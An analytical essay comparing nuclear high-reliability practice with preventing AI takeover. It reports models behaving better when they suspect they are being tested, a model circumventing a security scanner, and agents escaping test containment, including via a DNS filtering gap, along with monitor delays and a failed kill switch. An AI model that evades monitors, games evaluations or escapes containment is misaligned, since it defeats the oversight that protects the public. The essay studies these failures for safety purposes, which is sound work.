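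Some experiments find that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. A blogger, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, but the result closely fits Yudkowsky's worry.

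OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the rate. The Fable result may be compatible with this, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

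The direction of OpenAI's gap is reassuring, but it still means that test scores are an unreliable guide to real use. To fix this, researchers need to measure how suspecting a test changes models' behavior, as well as how often models suspect one. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much.

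None of this is evidence that the models want to take over, and it can't show how a system able to take over would behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

The findings also partly support Marks, because researchers noticed test awareness in systems whose failures are survivable. But they noticed it largely because models wrote down their suspicions, and models increasingly have less need to write out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take such a student about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends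 in AI Monitorability*, that some properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had expected.

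## Does the comparison between nuclear plants and advanced AI hold?

Schulman and Roe don't appear to have applied precluded events to advanced AI themselves. Chris Ansell, who directs the Berkeley research center that Schulman belongs to, has written about AI and reliability but takes a different approach. In *The AI Two-Step*, he asks whether AI will extend people's abilities or replace them. He cites a study that traced a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car to weak supervision and missing safety management as well as the technology.

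AI researchers have connected their field to research on high-reliability organizations (HROs). In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Dietterich argued that every AI system is deployed by a human organization, so in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must function as an HRO. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cited Schulman's early research and suggested that HRO theories might someday become quantitative principles for delegating tasks to powerful AI. Raymond Arnold expected companies to work on models that are dangerous to run. He spent a few hours on the HRO literature for *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* and found no strong takeaway.

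These writers borrow from HRO research in general, but the parallel between a precluded event and a one-shot problem is more specific. In both cases, people can't deal with the failure by trial and error, but that can mean three different things.

### What "no trial and error" can mean

Saying that a failure allows no second try can mean that the failure is unacceptable, that an organization is not allowed to learn by letting it happen, or that it would leave nobody able to learn from it.

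| Failure | Is it unacceptable? | May an organization plan to learn from it? | Could anyone learn from it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed prototype rocket explodes in a test | No | Yes | Yes |
| A reactor melts down | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI permanently disempowers humanity | Yes | No | No |

A precluded-event standard is a commitment about how to act, and it can survive a breach. Roe argues in *Reliable Infrastructure* that disasters only reinforce operators' and the public's commitment to the standard. The one-shot argument, by contrast, is a prediction that nobody would be able to recommit after a successful AI takeover.

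Nuclear engineers also plan for what happens when prevention fails. A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability* pointed out that some reactors have a core catcher, a structure that holds molten fuel if every other defense fails. CleanTechnica's *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn’t Happening* (2026) uses the 2003 blackout to argue that perfect prevention is impossible in complex systems, so AI developers should build for resilience too. That is good advice for failures people can recover from, but an essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) objects that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. The essay calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

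If an AI catastrophe would allow no second try, people have a stronger reason to adopt a standard of "never" for AI than for nuclear power. But that doesn't mean anyone could meet the standard. Schulman lists the conditions that let high-reliability organizations meet theirs, and AI developers satisfy few of them.

### Do developers understand what they are running?

High-reliability organizations (HROs) run mature technologies, which engineers understand from physical principles and long experience. AI developers build a model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they can't fully predict from those numbers what it will do in a new situation.

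Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who once worked alongside high-reliability engineers, thinks this gap is decisive. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he explains that these engineers know exactly what a system should do, which conditions it will meet, and how it works. He accepts that developers might make a language model 99.99% reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. But models sometimes go wrong in unusual situations, and he doesn't expect that to change unless developers understand the models more deeply.

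Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in critical computer systems, make a similar argument in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Engineers normally need to understand a critical component almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems that engineers can check. This is harder when the guard also needs AI, as when a system that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to recognize them first.

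OpenAI concedes part of this point in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before continuing any major training run. But OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

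American commercial nuclear power was also still maturing at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, when it was about twenty years old. The accident supplied some of the experience that operators later relied on. If AI developers need similar experience to become reliable, the one-shot argument implies that a catastrophe may happen before they gain it.

Another of Schulman's conditions is repetition. A power plant produces the same output every day, with steady supplies and fixed procedures, and low variation in its inputs helps keep variation in its outputs low. A chatbot's users can ask it for almost anything, and its developer soon replaces it with a more capable model. Each finished model answers an enormous number of requests, so developers gain plenty of experience with its ordinary use. But the one-shot argument is about a next model, and developers don't yet have that experience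 with it.

HRO operators can also agree on what counts as an error, while AI developers only sometimes can. It is a clear error when a model reaches the internet from a sealed test environment. But OpenAI describes a model that got around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable, though together they led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The model wrote openly that it was trying to circumvent the scanner. If it hadn't, reviewers would have had to judge the sequence for themselves. It is harder still to decide whether a change in training made a model more trustworthy or only better at passing tests.

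### Is there an agreed event, and will anyone pay to prevent it?

People agree that the event to preclude at a nuclear plant is a release of radiation. But people who talk about AI "doom" may mean human extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Their estimates of its probability range from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that it is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

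Disagreement about what the catastrophe would be weakens the comparison more than the spread of probability estimates does, because a standard of "never" doesn't rest on a probability estimate. Operators trace precursors back from a particular accident, and a sudden attack by one AI system would have different precursors from a slow loss of human influence. People might not recognize the slow loss until it was too late to reverse.

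Company policies don't set a standard of "never" either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model with dangerous capabilities once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. When its Astra model became the first to reach the top level for cyberattacks, "Critical", OpenAI required stronger safeguards for release, according to *Path to Astra*. This is closer to how operators manage avoided events, by weighing the risk against the benefits.

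Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can never reduce risks to "precisely zero" but can make them very small. A nuclear manager could say the same, but the burden of proof differs. A reactor crew may shut down because it doesn't know that conditions are safe, whereas Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want developers to slow down, and he proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

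AI developers also have weaker public and regulatory support than nuclear plants do for spending on safety or stopping work. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed that development needed to slow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). But the same month President Trump, who wants to keep the country's lead over China, said the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

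Much of the existing oversight also starts with the companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly treat the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies wrote for themselves as a way to hold them accountable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, the company began letting four outside organizations evaluate its models and safeguards from the inside. This gives outsiders a much better view, but a nuclear regulator can also order a plant to shut down.

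### Research organizations that must not fail

Schulman says that high-reliability organizations (HROs) are "not experimental or R&D organizations". People judge a research organization by whether it eventually succeeds, however many attempts fail first, but one failure can undo an HRO's record. He also doubts that his model fits organizations with one-off, high-risk missions, such as the Navy SEALs, because they may have no agreed precluded events or performance standards.

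The leading AI developers describe themselves as research organizations. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's main goals. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* names "learning from iterative deployment" as a principle. This is trial and error, which is a reasonable way to work when failures are survivable.

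A research organization might still run one part of its operation like an HRO. Scientists who study deadly viruses do new experiments in laboratories whose airlocks, suits and decontamination routines stay the same from day to day. AI developers could likewise keep their containment methods fixed and well understood while the models change. The precedent is only partly encouraging, since SARS infected researchers at a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and spread to others, one of whom died.

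### OpenAI's pause as a test case

OpenAI had to rebuild its containment after its models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included a two-week pause in some training and a new monitoring system. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

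The 30-minute rule is the closest match to how Schulman's reactor crews work. Those who want to continue must show that it is justified, even if this means some unnecessary stops.

On September 20, an AI agent escaped again, according to the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The agent was working on an information-retrieval task in a restricted training environment. It used its built-in search tool, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach a public chatbot. An automated monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

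OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It blocked the gap in two places and abandoned the training run, although the run's reward system already penalized such escapes. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research job, which stops its output within 35 seconds.

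This was a real response to a precursor. OpenAI paused over an incident that it considered less severe than July's, corrected the cause and strengthened the barrier, rather than treating the absence of harm as proof that its safeguards worked. It also said it expected to pause again.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running throughout the episode, so it doesn't show that the company could stop when stopping was expensive. A reactor crew that shuts down gives up the plant's electricity output. A closer test would be whether OpenAI would withdraw a popular model because of doubts about its safety.

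Stopping a model quickly also depends on detecting the problem quickly. In September, 18 minutes passed before a person received the alert, about thirty times as long as the new halt takes. The automatic stop should shorten that delay when a model does something that monitors recognize. But halting a model cannot take back what it has already sent, or stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

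A deeper difference is that an AI agent can search for a way out of its containment, while radiation can't. The September agent tried one route and then another. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap. A thousand attempts would then have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. A more capable model might also choose its attempts better, so engineers can't assume a barrier that held against one model will hold against the next.

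### Do HRO practices work elsewhere?

Other organizations, especially hospitals, have tried to copy high-reliability organizations without meeting all of Schulman's conditions. Schulman questions what reliability would mean for a mental hospital's treatment of individual patients. But some medical tasks are more standardized. Intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Bloodstream infections fell by about two thirds over 18 months.

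England then ran a similar program in nearly 200 units. Infections in adult units fell by about 60%, but they had already been falling, and researchers could not distinguish the program's effect from the existing trend.

Even the more favorable result provides little evidence about preventing an AI takeover. Catheter infections were common enough for hospitals to count them before and after the change. AI developers could count escapes from test environments too, but they would still have to assume that fewer escapes meant a lower risk of catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends HRO practices to AI developers but warns that these practices are "not a panacea" and that developers will have to go beyond them.

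### Could today's failures serve as precursors?

The best argument for the comparison is that AI developers already have many survivable failures to study. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026 and found three in which its models had escaped from a test environment because the network isolation was misconfigured. The two companies affected didn't notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

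Developers also respond to incidents in ways familiar to nuclear engineers, including by turning them into tests. After the model circumvented its scanner, OpenAI paused the model's internal use, built new evaluations from the incidents and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes using the lessons of such incidents to improve alignment, monitoring and security across the industry.

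Developers lack a model of how an AI catastrophe would happen. The NRC can estimate how much a broken generator adds to the probability of core damage because its analysts know how a loss of power leads to a melted core. Nobody can do that calculation for the September escape, which might be an early step toward a takeover or an ordinary security fault that happened to involve an AI.

Developers could treat every escape as a precursor anyway, which is roughly what OpenAI's 30-minute rule does. That would cover the failures their monitors can detect. It would help less with a model that behaves well until it has a real chance of taking over, because such a model might produce no precursors.
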